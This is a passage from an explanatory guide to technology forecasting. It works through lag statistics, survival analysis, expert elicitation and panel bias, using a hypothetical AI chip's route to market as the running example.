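El-Khoury and Kenley found that this holds for the early levels. Technologies that were slow from level 2 to 3 were nearly always slow from level 3 to 4 (the correlation between the logarithms of the two times was 0.905), and the correlation between the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 was 0.64. After level 6, the times were almost unrelated to those of the early steps. The researchers suggest that this may be because, at about level 6, a laboratory passes the technology to people building an operational system.

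They then tested several forecasting methods, training each on some of the technologies and using it to predict the remaining steps of another, first from its opening step alone, then from its first two steps, and so on. The benchmark method predicted the median time for every step, regardless of the technology's own history. The best alternative was a form of autoregression, which estimates the time for each future step from the times of the completed steps, using relationships found in the other technologies. It reduced an index of forecast errors by 15 per cent, from 13.2 to 11.2. Most methods beat the median up to level 5, and all did worse on the late steps.

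One of their examples shows that a fast start can mislead. Electro-expulsive de-icing took a year or less over each of its first five steps, but the move from level 6 to level 7 took 6 years. A forecast based on the first step alone predicted 1.2 years for that move, and one based on all five predicted 4.3.

Even the 15 per cent may be partly luck, because the researchers compared many methods on very few technologies. They advise using the simple median until someone tests the better-scoring methods on more data. For a chip at level 4, slow early progress is some reason to expect a slow next step, but it is little help in predicting the steps the chip will face after level 6.

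### Planned schedules and simulated ones

El-Khoury and Kenley had another dataset with 30 times as many technologies. It covers 582 that the US Army commissioned between the 2005 and 2009 financial years. However, most of the dates were planned, based on how long people promised each step would take. The researchers read the dates off low-resolution charts in briefings, with errors of up to half a year, and most technologies have dates for only one or two steps.

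The Army data were good enough to test whether the levels mark distinct stages. El-Khoury added random variation to the promised times, to imitate how defence projects miss their dates, and still found clear differences between the steps. But the twelve remembered histories are more useful for forecasting actual dates. Using the 582 schedules as a reference class would reintroduce the inside view, because the average of many optimistic plans is still optimistic. A larger sample would make that average look more precise without removing the optimism.

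Actual dates can also feed a simulation. Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022), in *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, collected readiness dates for about 400 components of American nuclear weapons. A weapon under modernisation typically has 30 to 50 major components, each at its own level, so one median lag is not much use for the whole programme. The method works in four steps:

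1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the time that components took over each step of the scale.
2. Add the means of the steps that a new component still has to climb. Square the standard deviations, add the squares and take the square root of the total.
3. Use these figures to simulate the progress of every component, with random variation, and repeat the simulation many times. This is a *Monte Carlo* simulation.
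4. Read off the programme's dates. Development engineering ends when 80 per cent of components reach level 6, and the first complete weapon is ready when 95 per cent reach level 8.

*Using TRLs to Predict the Future* (Schendt, 2022) reports an example from Metcalf and colleagues in which a new programme needed more time for both development and production engineering than its managers had planned. The programme started with less mature components than its predecessors. Metcalf and colleagues altered the published figures because the real ones are not cleared for release, so outsiders cannot check the result.

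The second step assumes that the durations of the development steps are independent, but in the NASA data the early ones are not. If two durations each have a standard deviation of 1 year, their total has a standard deviation of 1.4 years when they are independent, but nearly 2 years when their correlation is 0.9. The weapons model also uses normal distributions, which give very long delays like the tiltrotor's less probability than a lognormal would. Both choices probably make the range of simulated schedules too narrow.

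The weapons researchers also point out that components that have already reached level 7 or 8 tend to be the easy ones. Because the data omit the components that made programmes late, the estimates are too short.

### Technologies missing from the list

*Survivorship bias* arises when a sample contains only technologies that succeeded. All 13 technologies behind the 18-year median were commercial successes. The NASA sample has only technologies that reached level 6 or level 9, and El-Khoury and Kenley say that it therefore cannot be used to forecast the risk of cancellation. They also see an advantage in this, because they did not have to model budget cuts and changes of mind. But those events matter a great deal to a forecast of whether a product will exist at all.

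Survivorship bias makes success look more likely because it leaves out the technologies that never arrive. It can also make the lags look shorter by leaving out the slowest cases, as in the American data on sales takeoff.

Drug companies have to report much of their progress to regulators, so researchers can see more of the failures. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) uses about 64,000 records, each following a drug through one stage of development. On average, drugs that passed a stage took 23.8 months and those that failed took 37.5 months, while those with no recorded outcome had already spent 47.4 months in the stage. The same pattern appeared at all five stages, from discovery to the application for approval. Most of the drugs had been in their stage for more than two years or had no recorded outcome, so timing only the successes would underestimate how long a stage lasts.

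### Counting technologies that are still waiting

A technology that had not arrived when the data were collected is a *censored case*. Its final lag is unknown, but it must be longer than the wait so far. In the drug data, 73 per cent of records are censored.

*Total Technology Readiness Level* (Yu, Wahls and colleagues) describes three aircraft technologies of this kind that NASA and Boeing tested. Each worked in flight, reached about readiness level 6 and then stalled.

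- *Riblets* are tiny grooves in a film or paint on the aircraft's skin. NASA flew them on a Learjet in 1986 and measured 8 per cent less drag. Airlines still needed to know how the film would wear and who would maintain it.
- *Bug-phobic coatings* keep insects off the wing so that air flows over it smoothly. They flew on a Boeing 757 in 2015. They were awkward to install and maintain, and they changed the colour of the wing, which would have clashed with an airline's livery.
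- *Active flow control* blows air over the tail so that designers can make it smaller. It flew on the same aircraft in 2015, with a heat exchanger mounted on the outside to supply the air. Nobody had yet worked out how to manufacture it, fit it into a production aircraft or certify it.

In data that end in 2021, the correct entries for these lags are "more than 35 years" for riblets and "more than 6 years" for each of the other two. Recording any of them as "never" would be wrong, because a technology can still be deployed after a long delay. In 2021, 35 years after the Learjet flight, Lufthansa Technik and the chemicals company BASF announced that they would fit riblets to Lufthansa Cargo's whole fleet of Boeing 777 freighters in 2022.

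The *Kaplan-Meier estimator* includes such entries when it estimates the share of technologies yet to arrive after any given number of years. Each time a technology arrives, the estimator multiplies the current share by the fraction of cases under observation that did not arrive at that moment. A censored case counts as yet to arrive until its observation ends, then leaves the calculation. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (2022) uses the method to study how long software projects stay active, with about 62 per cent of its cases censored. If no case is censored, the result is the same curve as counting the remaining cases at each point, as *Too much information* (2022) notes.

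The three stalled technologies and the twelve complete NASA records make a small example, with lags measured from level 6 to level 9. Seven of the 15 technologies arrive within 5.7 years, so 8 in 15, or 53 per cent, have yet to arrive. The coatings and the flow control drop out of the calculation at year 6, leaving six technologies. One of those six arrives next, at 8.5 years, so the share yet to arrive falls by a sixth, from 53 to 44 per cent. The share is now below 50 per cent, so the median lag is 8.5 years.

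Including the three stalled technologies as censored cases raises the median lag by more than half, from 5.4 years to 8.5. Treating their waits so far as completed lags would have given 6 years. The 8.5-year figure is not a fair estimate for aircraft technology in general, because one study chose its cases after they had succeeded and the other chose them because they had stalled. It also excludes the seven NASA records that stop at level 6, because nobody recorded how long those technologies had been waiting there.

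The estimator assumes that cases no longer tracked have the same prospects as those that still are. That is reasonable if the data end in 2021, but not if people stop reporting on a device because they have given up on it. In the drug study, more than a third of the records are labelled "no development reported". The study repeats its analysis with those records treated as censored, counted as failures, and left out. A forecaster can do the same with chips whose makers have stopped reporting on them.

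### Allowing for technologies that never arrive

A Kaplan-Meier curve cannot extend beyond the longest wait in the data, censored or not. A lognormal curve can, but it implies that every technology eventually arrives. A *cure model* assumes that only a share *s* of technologies will ever arrive, with lags that follow some distribution. (The name comes from medicine, where some patients never relapse.) If *F(t)* is the proportion of arriving technologies that arrive within *t* years, the proportion of all technologies that do so is *s* × *F(t)*.

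Estimating *s* is difficult because a very slow technology and a dead one look the same until the data cover a period longer than the slowest lags. Riblets, for example, looked dead for decades. A list of successes alone can't be used to estimate *s*, because it omits the failures. The forecaster needs a list drawn up at the start, such as every device of a certain kind that laboratories reported in a given decade, and has to trace what became of each one.

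Where such records exist, the share can be low. In the drug data, among drugs with known outcomes, about 68 per cent pass the first phase of human trials, 39 per cent the second, 61 per cent the third and 91 per cent the final application, which means about 15 per cent get from the first trial to approval. Drugs fail for medical reasons that do not apply to chips, so this is not an estimate for hardware, but it shows that the share can be well below half even for products that have already passed years of laboratory tests.

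### The stylised chip

The chip in the running example is nine years past its laboratory demonstration and has not yet become a product. Suppose first that every such chip eventually reaches the market, and that the lags are lognormal with a median of 18 years and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale. The median comes from Gross and colleagues. The 0.6 is a round number that roughly matches their published range. Their 13 lags have a log standard deviation of 0.65 to 0.69, depending on how one treats the gas turbine. With these assumed values, 90 per cent of lags fall between about 7 and 48 years.

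1. *Share that arrives within 9 years.* Subtract the logarithm of the median from the logarithm of 9 and divide by 0.6: (ln 9 − ln 18) / 0.6 = −1.155. In a normal distribution, 12.4 per cent of cases lie below this point.
2. *Share that arrives within 14 years.* In the same way, (ln 14 − ln 18) / 0.6 = −0.419, and 33.8 per cent lie below it.
3. *Share that arrives between years 9 and 14.* The difference is 21.4 per cent.
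4. *Allowance for the wait so far.* The chip is not among the 12.4 per cent that arrived early, so it belongs to the other 87.6 per cent. Its chance is 21.4 / 87.6, or about 24 per cent.

The fourth step turns the figure into a *conditional probability*, the chance of an event given what has already happened. Skipping this step would have given 21 per cent. Using the 33.8 per cent from the second step is a worse mistake, because that figure includes nine years in which the chip is known not to have arrived.

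Now suppose that only half of such chips ever arrive. Out of 1,000 chips, 500 will reach the market at some point. About 62 of them do so within nine years, which leaves 938 still waiting. Another 107 arrive in the next five years, and 107 / 938 is about 11 per cent. In general, the chance is

*s* × 0.214 / (1 − *s* × 0.124).

If a quarter arrive, this is 0.0534 / 0.969, or about 5.5 per cent.

Nearly all the inputs are assumptions. The median was measured, but on other technologies and using debatable dates. The lognormal shape and the spread of 0.6 are modelling choices, though the exact spread makes little difference here (0.4 and 0.8 both give about 23 per cent if every chip arrives). The shares of a half and a quarter are not based on data.

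The next table repeats it with medians from other sources, keeping the 0.6.

| Median lag | Basis for the median | All arrive | Half arrive | A quarter arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | NASA's aircraft technologies, level 4 to 8 | 58% | 17% | 7% |
| 15 years | The 13 energy technologies, with earlier sale dates | 32% | 14% | 7% |
| 18 years | The same 13, with the published dates | 24% | 11% | 5.5% |
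| 30 years | Average from invention to commercialisation in American markets | 8% | 4% | 2% |

If every chip eventually arrives, the choice of median changes the answer sevenfold. The choice matters less if many chips never arrive, because a short median then has two opposite effects. The chips that do arrive come sooner, but nine years without a product is stronger evidence that this one will never arrive. Those nine years lower the chance that the chip will ever arrive from 50 per cent to 30 per cent if the median is 8 years, but only to 47 per cent if it is 18 years.

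The two models differ more as the wait grows. After 40 years without a product, the model in which half of devices eventually arrive gives a chance of under 3 per cent that one will appear in the next five years. The model in which all of them arrive still gives 31 per cent, which is hard to believe and barely reflects the device's history.

A direct count gives a rough check on the 24 per cent. Of the 13 energy technologies, ten had no product nine years after their start date, and three of those ten (30 per cent) had one by year 14. With the earlier sale dates, it was two out of nine (22 per cent). The main weakness of all three figures is that they are based only on technologies that succeeded.

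All these figures leave out the reason for the wait, which can matter a great deal. Ford began work on voice controls for cars in 1983 and kept them in early development for a decade. In 1993 the company found that processors were finally fast enough and memory cheap enough, and that drivers wanted more features with less distraction. The controls appeared in Jaguars of the 1999 model year. Engineers who followed the price of memory could have forecast that date better than anyone who knew only how long the project had waited.

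## Asking experts for dates, and how such forecasts have fared

Specialists may know what must happen before a device can be deployed, but they still misjudge dates and tend to be overconfident. Expert elicitation consists largely of precautions against these errors.

Organisers usually take the steps in roughly the order below, though not much research supports the details. Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018) reached the same view when they reviewed elicitations in health economics in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*. Psychologists have documented the errors experts make better than they have documented ways to correct them.

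### Preparing the question and the panel

The organiser first writes a question that someone can later settle. In 1964 RAND, an American research organisation, published a prediction that reliable weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that the wording doesn't specify how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Experts who interpret such a question differently will seem to disagree about the future even if they expect the same thing to happen.

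For the hypothetical AI chip, the organiser can ask whether the first delivery to an independent customer, the end event defined earlier, will happen by the end of year 14. The organiser should also name the person who will decide the answer. It helps to ask two colleagues about an awkward case, such as a maker that rents out time on its chips through a cloud service but sells none. If they disagree about whether that counts, the question needs another sentence to settle the case.

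Next comes the choice of experts. The people who built the chip know most about it, but they may know little about compilers or about what data centres will buy, and they often have a stake in an early date. A panel can include them alongside a manufacturing engineer and a likely customer, as long as the organiser records who stands to gain. (How many experts are enough, and how far volunteers resemble the rest of their field, are separate problems.)

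Everyone then receives the same short briefing on the chip's current state and on how long comparable devices took. The past lags are meant to counter the inside view, but the briefing can cause *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. An expert who reads that the median lag is 18 years may just adjust 18 up or down a little. Showing the whole spread of lags, including devices that never arrived, makes a single anchor less likely. The organiser can also collect a private estimate before the briefing and compare it with the later one. After the briefing, the experts' answers are no longer independent of the lag data, which matters to anyone who later combines the two.

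### Taking the estimates

An expert who first names a most likely date tends to build a range around it, usually one that is too narrow. Organisers therefore ask for an early and a late date first and the middle date last. They define the early date as one the product has, say, a 5 per cent chance of arriving before, and the late date as one it has the same chance of arriving after.

This order guards against overconfidence, which is common and often severe. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the true values in past technology forecasts fell outside experts' ranges too often. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) cites a review in which untrained people answering fairly hard general-knowledge questions were also overconfident. When they claimed 90 per cent confidence, they were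 right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. An interviewer can counter overconfidence by asking the expert to imagine that the chip went on sale before the low date and to explain how it happened. If the explanation comes easily, the low date is probably too late.

If a chip may never reach the market, the organiser should first ask experts for the probability that it ever arrives, and then for the low, high and middle dates assuming that it does. An expert who sees a 30 per cent chance that the chip never arrives can't give a date by which arrival is 95 per cent likely, because no such date exists. The probability corresponds to the share *s* in a cure model, and the dates correspond to the model's distribution of lags.

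The experts also write down their reasons, including the best reason they can think of that they might be wrong. These may reveal that one expert has misread the question, or that another knows about a pilot production line the others haven't heard of. They may also show that four experts are relying on the same press release, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

Experts give their estimates in private before they talk to each other, because in an open meeting people defer to the most senior or most confident speaker, and a group can settle on a view that nobody has examined (*groupthink*). One remedy is the *Delphi method*, in which the organiser circulates everyone's answers and reasons without names, and each expert then revises privately. Some organisers also hold a discussion between rounds so that people can share evidence, but they still collect the final answers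 in private and do not require agreement. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) cites work by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong in which averages of experts' estimates were markedly more accurate than forecasts that groups made jointly.

The organiser then combines the answers. Suppose five experts put the chance that the chip is on sale by the end of year 14 at 5, 10, 10, 20 and 55 per cent. The mean is 20 per cent and the median is 10. The mean is higher because it gives more weight to the lone optimist's answer. That is justified if she knows of a signed contract, but not if she owns shares in the company, and her written reasons may show which is the case. Averaging probabilities for the same date is safer than averaging the dates themselves. If one expert expects year 12 and another year 40, the average is year 26, which both may think unlikely.

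### Equal weights and Cooke's weights

A simple mean counts every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, often called the *classical model*, that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organiser knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For a panel on chips, the organiser might ask how long past devices took to reach the market.

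Each expert gives a low, middle and high value for every question, with a 5 per cent chance of the truth lying below the low value and 5 per cent above the high one. The three values mark out four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers. Call these expected shares *p* and the actual shares *s* (a different *s* from the one in the cure model). Over *N* questions, the mismatch is

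*D* = Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*),

summed over the four intervals. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through bad luck, have a value of 2*ND* at least this large. It comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and a score near zero means that luck is a poor excuse.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an *information score* that rewards narrow ones:

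*I* = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *r*),

where *r* is the share of the whole plausible range that each interval covers. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions about past lags, with a plausible range from 0 to 50 years. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same low, middle and high values for every question. Expert A says 5, 15 and 40 years, and expert B says 10, 15 and 20. Two of the ten true lags fall outside A's range, one on each side, and four fall outside B's, two on each side. For each expert, half of the remaining lags are below the middle value and half are above it.

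| Expert | Lags outside the range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 0.828 | 0.214 | 0.177 | 60% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.101 | 1.160 | 0.117 | 40% |

B is overconfident but still gets 40 per cent of the weight because B's range is much narrower. If two of the ten lags had been different, one 8 years instead of 12 and the other 25 instead of 18, A's scores would stay the same, but B would miss six of the ten. B's calibration score would drop to 0.0018, and B's weight would fall from 40 per cent to about 1 per cent. Many organisers set a minimum calibration score and would then exclude B altogether. With so few questions, an expert's weight can depend on luck.

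Weights fitted to a set of questions will look good on those same questions. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 elicitations. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when both were scored on the questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke then set the weights on 80 per cent of each study's questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the methods were equally good.

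In the same comparison, the weighted forecasts were less well calibrated on the held-out questions than the equally weighted ones, with a calibration score about three-quarters as high. They scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had questioned the method in 2008 after a smaller check found no reliable advantage on held-out questions. Even the larger test covers only questions with known answers, not the forecasts the organisers had convened the panels to make.

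Good test questions about hardware dates are also hard to write, because someone who remembers when the first LED bulbs went on sale will score well on a question about LEDs without being any better at forecasting. Weighting experts equally is a sensible default, since a range that reflects the real uncertainty is more useful here than a narrow one. An organiser with ten or more good test questions can calculate the forecast both with equal weights and with weights based on test scores, and show how far apart the results are.

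### Asking for a probability or for a year

An organiser can fix the year and ask for a probability ("How likely is it that the chip is on sale by the end of year 14?"), or fix a probability and ask for the year ("By when is there a 50 per cent chance that the chip is on sale?"). People often answer the two questions inconsistently, so their answers don't lie on a single curve of probability against year.

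Katja Grace and colleagues, who run large surveys of AI researchers, randomly assign respondents to give either the probability that advanced AI will arrive by certain fixed years or the years by which its arrival reaches certain fixed probabilities. Respondents asked for probabilities have tended to put the arrival later than those asked for years. Neither group can be shown to be right, so the results of a survey that uses only one form may reflect the wording of the question rather than what respondents believe about the future.

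The fixed-probability form has a more basic problem when a chip may never arrive. In the earlier model with a median lag of 18 years and half of all chips arriving, the waiting chip has only a 47 per cent chance of ever reaching the market, so there is no year by which it is more likely than not to be on sale. An expert who holds this view may still answer "year 20", because that is the median among chips that do still arrive. A forecaster who took that answer at face value would put the probability of a product by year 20 at 50 per cent, about double the model's 23 per cent.

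The running example asks about a five-year window, so the fixed-year form fits it. This form is also easy to score, since the event either has or hasn't happened by the deadline. But the years in the question can act as anchors. Someone who sees 5, 10 and 20 years on the form may assume that the organiser considers those dates reasonable. Asking both ways takes a few more minutes, and an expert whose answers conflict can decide which to change.

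### What became of past technology forecasts

Several researchers have checked old forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether accuracy depended on the method, the horizon and seven other attributes. Its sample had 310 verified forecasts and was later extended to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Mullins, a co-author of the 2013 study, then checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to spacecraft.

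Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) covers 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, had called very likely by 2000. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) covers 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, taken from five sources, including a novel.

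| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | 1 to 10 years | Event within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 38 to 39% |
| Fye and colleagues | (same sample) | 11 years or more | Same | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 years or more | Same, or within the range the forecast gave | 35% |
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Average rating of "good" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
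| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 years | Technology available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Differences in scoring probably explain most of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent. Suppose someone forecast in 1995 that a device would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. The forecast fails under the 30 per cent rule, which required the device to appear within seven and a half years of 2020. Kott and Perconti would give it full marks, because the device was available by the deadline.

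Kott and Perconti were lenient in other ways too. They counted a technology if it had reached readiness level 8, was on sale, or was in experimental use in any technologically developed country. Their ten assessors, all senior US Army scientists, could give partial credit, and most of those who assessed a prediction about tilt-rotor combat aircraft gave it half. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements too vague to judge and removed qualifications such as "if research makes sufficient progress". However, they published in 2018, when a few predictions marked wrong still had time to come true. Their 76 per cent is the more relevant kind of score when the question is whether something will exist by a deadline, but forecasts of the date itself have a much worse record.

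The 14 per cent figure makes the effect of horizon look clearer than it is. Mullins found no real difference in success rates, which were 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond 20. However, the rule allows an error of 3 years on a ten-year forecast and 9 years on a thirty-year one, so a constant hit rate still means that errors in years grow with the horizon. Albright's forecasts all had the same deadline and nearly the same start, as did Kott and Perconti's, so neither set can show an effect of horizon.

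The accuracy of forecasts varied widely by field. In Albright's study, about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than half in any other field. Kott and Perconti found average scores of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Fye and colleagues also found better results for computers and robots, but could not explain why.

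Albright suggested that computing forecasts did well because steady trends in cost and performance were already visible in 1967. Forecasts about a new type of AI chip may not share this advantage. Among the best-rated of the 100 forecasts were widespread business use of computers and cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Neither depended on one particular device. The hypothetical chip is one of several devices that could meet the same need, so it may stay in the laboratory even if a forecaster is right about the need.

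Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to criticise than their hit rate. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser rejects a milder reading of that remark because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations at odds that imply probabilities of up to 83 per cent. They must therefore have considered the innovations on the main list even more likely, yet fewer than half of them happened.

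### Experts, trends and the direction of error

In Mullins's study, only 10 of the 61 forecasts that came from asking experts succeeded (16 per cent), against 38 of the 80 that extended a numerical trend (48 per cent). These figures are weak evidence of how the same experts and trends would compare on one set of questions. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study that also produced the weather forecast, and many of that study's statements are hard to interpret. One was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Half of the trend forecasts were United Nations projections of urban and rural population, which changes slowly. Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, found it hard to learn from for reasons like these.

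Fye and colleagues offer a more favourable account of experts. Trend methods predicted timing most accurately, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened. They conclude that experts are best at judging *if* an event will occur, while quantitative methods are best for predicting *when*. This supports asking an expert separately whether the chip will arrive. The evidence is not strong, though, because the experts may have chosen easier events, and nobody asked a comparison group about the same ones.

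Both studies also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this comparison leaves out events that had not yet happened, because measuring an error in years requires an actual date. Many forecasts for these censored cases were too early, so the finding may not contradict the optimism that Flyvbjerg found in transport projects.

Experts have clearly been too pessimistic in some areas. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' past forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 with forecasts from two simple models. In one model, costs fall with cumulative production (*Wright's law*), and in the other they fall with time (a form of *Moore's law*). The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it, but nearly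 every forecast by either method was too high. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models'. The researchers caution, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that they studied one period and a group of technologies whose costs are correlated.

This finding concerns costs rather than dates, and solar panels were already on sale, whereas the hypothetical chip has no sales from which to draw a cost curve. It still shows that people who know a technology well are not always optimistic about it. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, a 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives another example. It surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The institute says that recent results on AI benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do) suggest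 that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

One possible explanation is that these experts were forecasting whole fields. Many companies compete to make solar panels cheaper or AI systems more capable, and if one fails another may succeed. Kahneman and Tversky's account of late plans applies best to a single team's project, which has no other team to succeed in its place. Adding a fixed number of years to every expert's date to correct for optimism could make some forecasts worse. Questions about one maker's chip may need a different correction from questions about any chip of that type.

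Another approach is to ask experts about a technology's characteristics and calculate the forecast from their answers. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising. They converted the ratings into rates of cost reduction, using data from older technologies. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. For AI chips, forecasters might similarly ask experts how many unfamiliar manufacturing steps a design needs and how much existing software it can run, then look up how long similar chips took to be deployed. This would require a good set of dated cases from computing.

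## Judging a small, self-selected panel

A panel can be small even when the organiser words the question well and briefs everyone properly. Suppose an organiser invites 60 specialists to estimate the chance that the hypothetical AI chip will be on sale by the end of year 14, and 12 reply. Their estimates are 5, 10, 15, 25, 30, 35, 40, 50, 55, 65, 70 and 80 per cent, with a mean of 40 per cent and a median of 37.5 per cent.

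These 12 people are a *self-selected panel* because they chose to take part. Their average can mislead in three ways. Twelve answers may be too few to show what specialists in general think. The 12 may share a mistaken belief that skews their answers in the same direction. And people who reply may hold different views from people who don't. A bigger panel recruited in the same way would fix only the first problem.

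### Too few answers

If the 12 panelists are a random sample from a large group of specialists, the coin-toss method used for the NASA lags gives an interval for the group's median. Each panelist whose answer is below that median counts as a head.

The third-lowest answer can be above the group's median only if two or fewer of the 12 people are below the median. If each person is independently as likely to be above the median as below it, there are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely outcomes. Two or fewer people are below the median in 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 of them, a chance of 1.9 per cent. By symmetry, the tenth-lowest answer has the same chance of being below the median. In the remaining 96.1 per cent of cases, the group's median lies between the third-lowest and tenth-lowest answers.

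| Answers used as limits | Interval for this panel | Chance that it contains the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd and 11th | 10 to 70% | 99.4% |
| 3rd and 10th | 15 to 65% | 96.1% |
| 4th and 9th | 25 to 55% | 85.4% |

If the group consists of only the 60 people invited, the middle interval has about a 98 per cent chance of containing the median, slightly higher than the table shows, because the sample is a fifth of the whole group. A 95 per cent interval needs a panel of at least six. With five people, even the range from the lowest answer to the highest has only a 94 per cent chance of containing the median.

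This interval measures uncertainty about the group's opinion, not about the chip. If 1,000 randomly chosen specialists had answered with the same spread, the interval would be only about five points wide. A forecaster would then know quite precisely that the typical specialist's estimate is close to 37 per cent, but still wouldn't know whether typical specialists are good at predicting when chips will be deployed.

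### Shared errors

Averaging improves an estimate because one person's error partly cancels another's, but it does not remove errors that everyone shares. If all 12 experts rely on the same company roadmap that is two years too optimistic, the average will be too optimistic.

The *effective number of experts* puts a figure on this problem. Here an expert's error is the gap between their answer and the best answer that the available evidence could support. Let every expert's error have the same variance, σ², and let the errors of any two experts have the correlation *r*. The variance of the average of *n* answers has two parts, one from the *n* individual errors and one from the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs:

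(*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²) / *n*² = σ² (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent experts would have a variance of σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 12 experts with *r* = 0.5, *m* is 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1 / *r*, so a panel with *r* = 0.5 can never be worth more than two independent experts.

| Correlation of errors | 12 experts | 60 experts | 1,000 experts | Upper limit |
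|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Shared errors are hard to notice because they make the experts' answers more alike. Suppose each expert's error has a standard deviation of 20 points and the correlation between any two experts' errors, *r*, is 0.5. The answers will then have a standard deviation of only about 14 points around their average, since the shared part of the error moves them all together. Someone who treated the 12 answers as independent would calculate a standard error of about 4 points for their average, when the correct figure is nearly 15.

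To estimate *r*, a forecaster needs a set of questions with known answers, such as those used for Cooke's weights, because the answers to a single question can't show whether the same experts tend to miss in the same direction. Without such a set, *r* is a guess, and the forecaster should try more than one value.

Choosing different kinds of people helps more than inviting more of the same kind. If the 12 experts with *r* = 0.5 are joined by one equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs, the simple average of the 13 answers is as accurate as the average of about 2.1 independent experts. No number of the original kind could match that. A manufacturing engineer who has never read the chip company's roadmap might come close to being such an outsider, though few people in one industry make wholly unrelated errors.

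### Unrepresentative volunteers

Of the 60 people invited, 48 said nothing. If those 48 would have averaged 20 per cent, the mean for all 60 is

(12 × 40 + 48 × 20) / 60 = 24 per cent.

The panel's 40 per cent is then 16 points too high as an estimate of the whole invited group's average. This *non-response bias* equals the share of people who did not answer (80 per cent) times the difference between respondents' and non-respondents' averages (20 points). It does not depend on the panel's size, so 1,200 replies from 6,000 invitations could be just as misleading.

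With no information about the 48 people who didn't reply, the group's mean could be anywhere from 8 per cent (if all of them would have said 0) to 88 per cent (if all would have said 100). Nobody expects either extreme, but the bounds show how much the 40 per cent figure depends on an assumption about those people. An open call on a website or mailing list is worse, because the organiser doesn't know how many people saw it and decided not to answer.

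People who are developing a device, or have invested in it, have several reasons to volunteer for a panel. The subject interests them, they probably already have an opinion, and a published forecast of early deployment could help them raise money. Someone who gave up on the technology years ago may ignore the invitation. But some developers may not answer either, because their company forbids it or because they are worried about a defect and prefer to keep quiet.

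Excluding developers would remove a bias, but it would also remove much of the knowledge the organiser wanted. Developers have seen the yield figures and know which customer has asked for samples. Suppose the four highest answers in the panel of 12 came from people with a stake in the chip. Their mean is 67.5 per cent, against about 26 for the other eight. The gap could come from optimism or from information that the other eight lack, and the organiser cannot tell which from the numbers alone. The organiser can ask the four what they know that would change an outsider's mind.

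### The yearly survey on quantum computers

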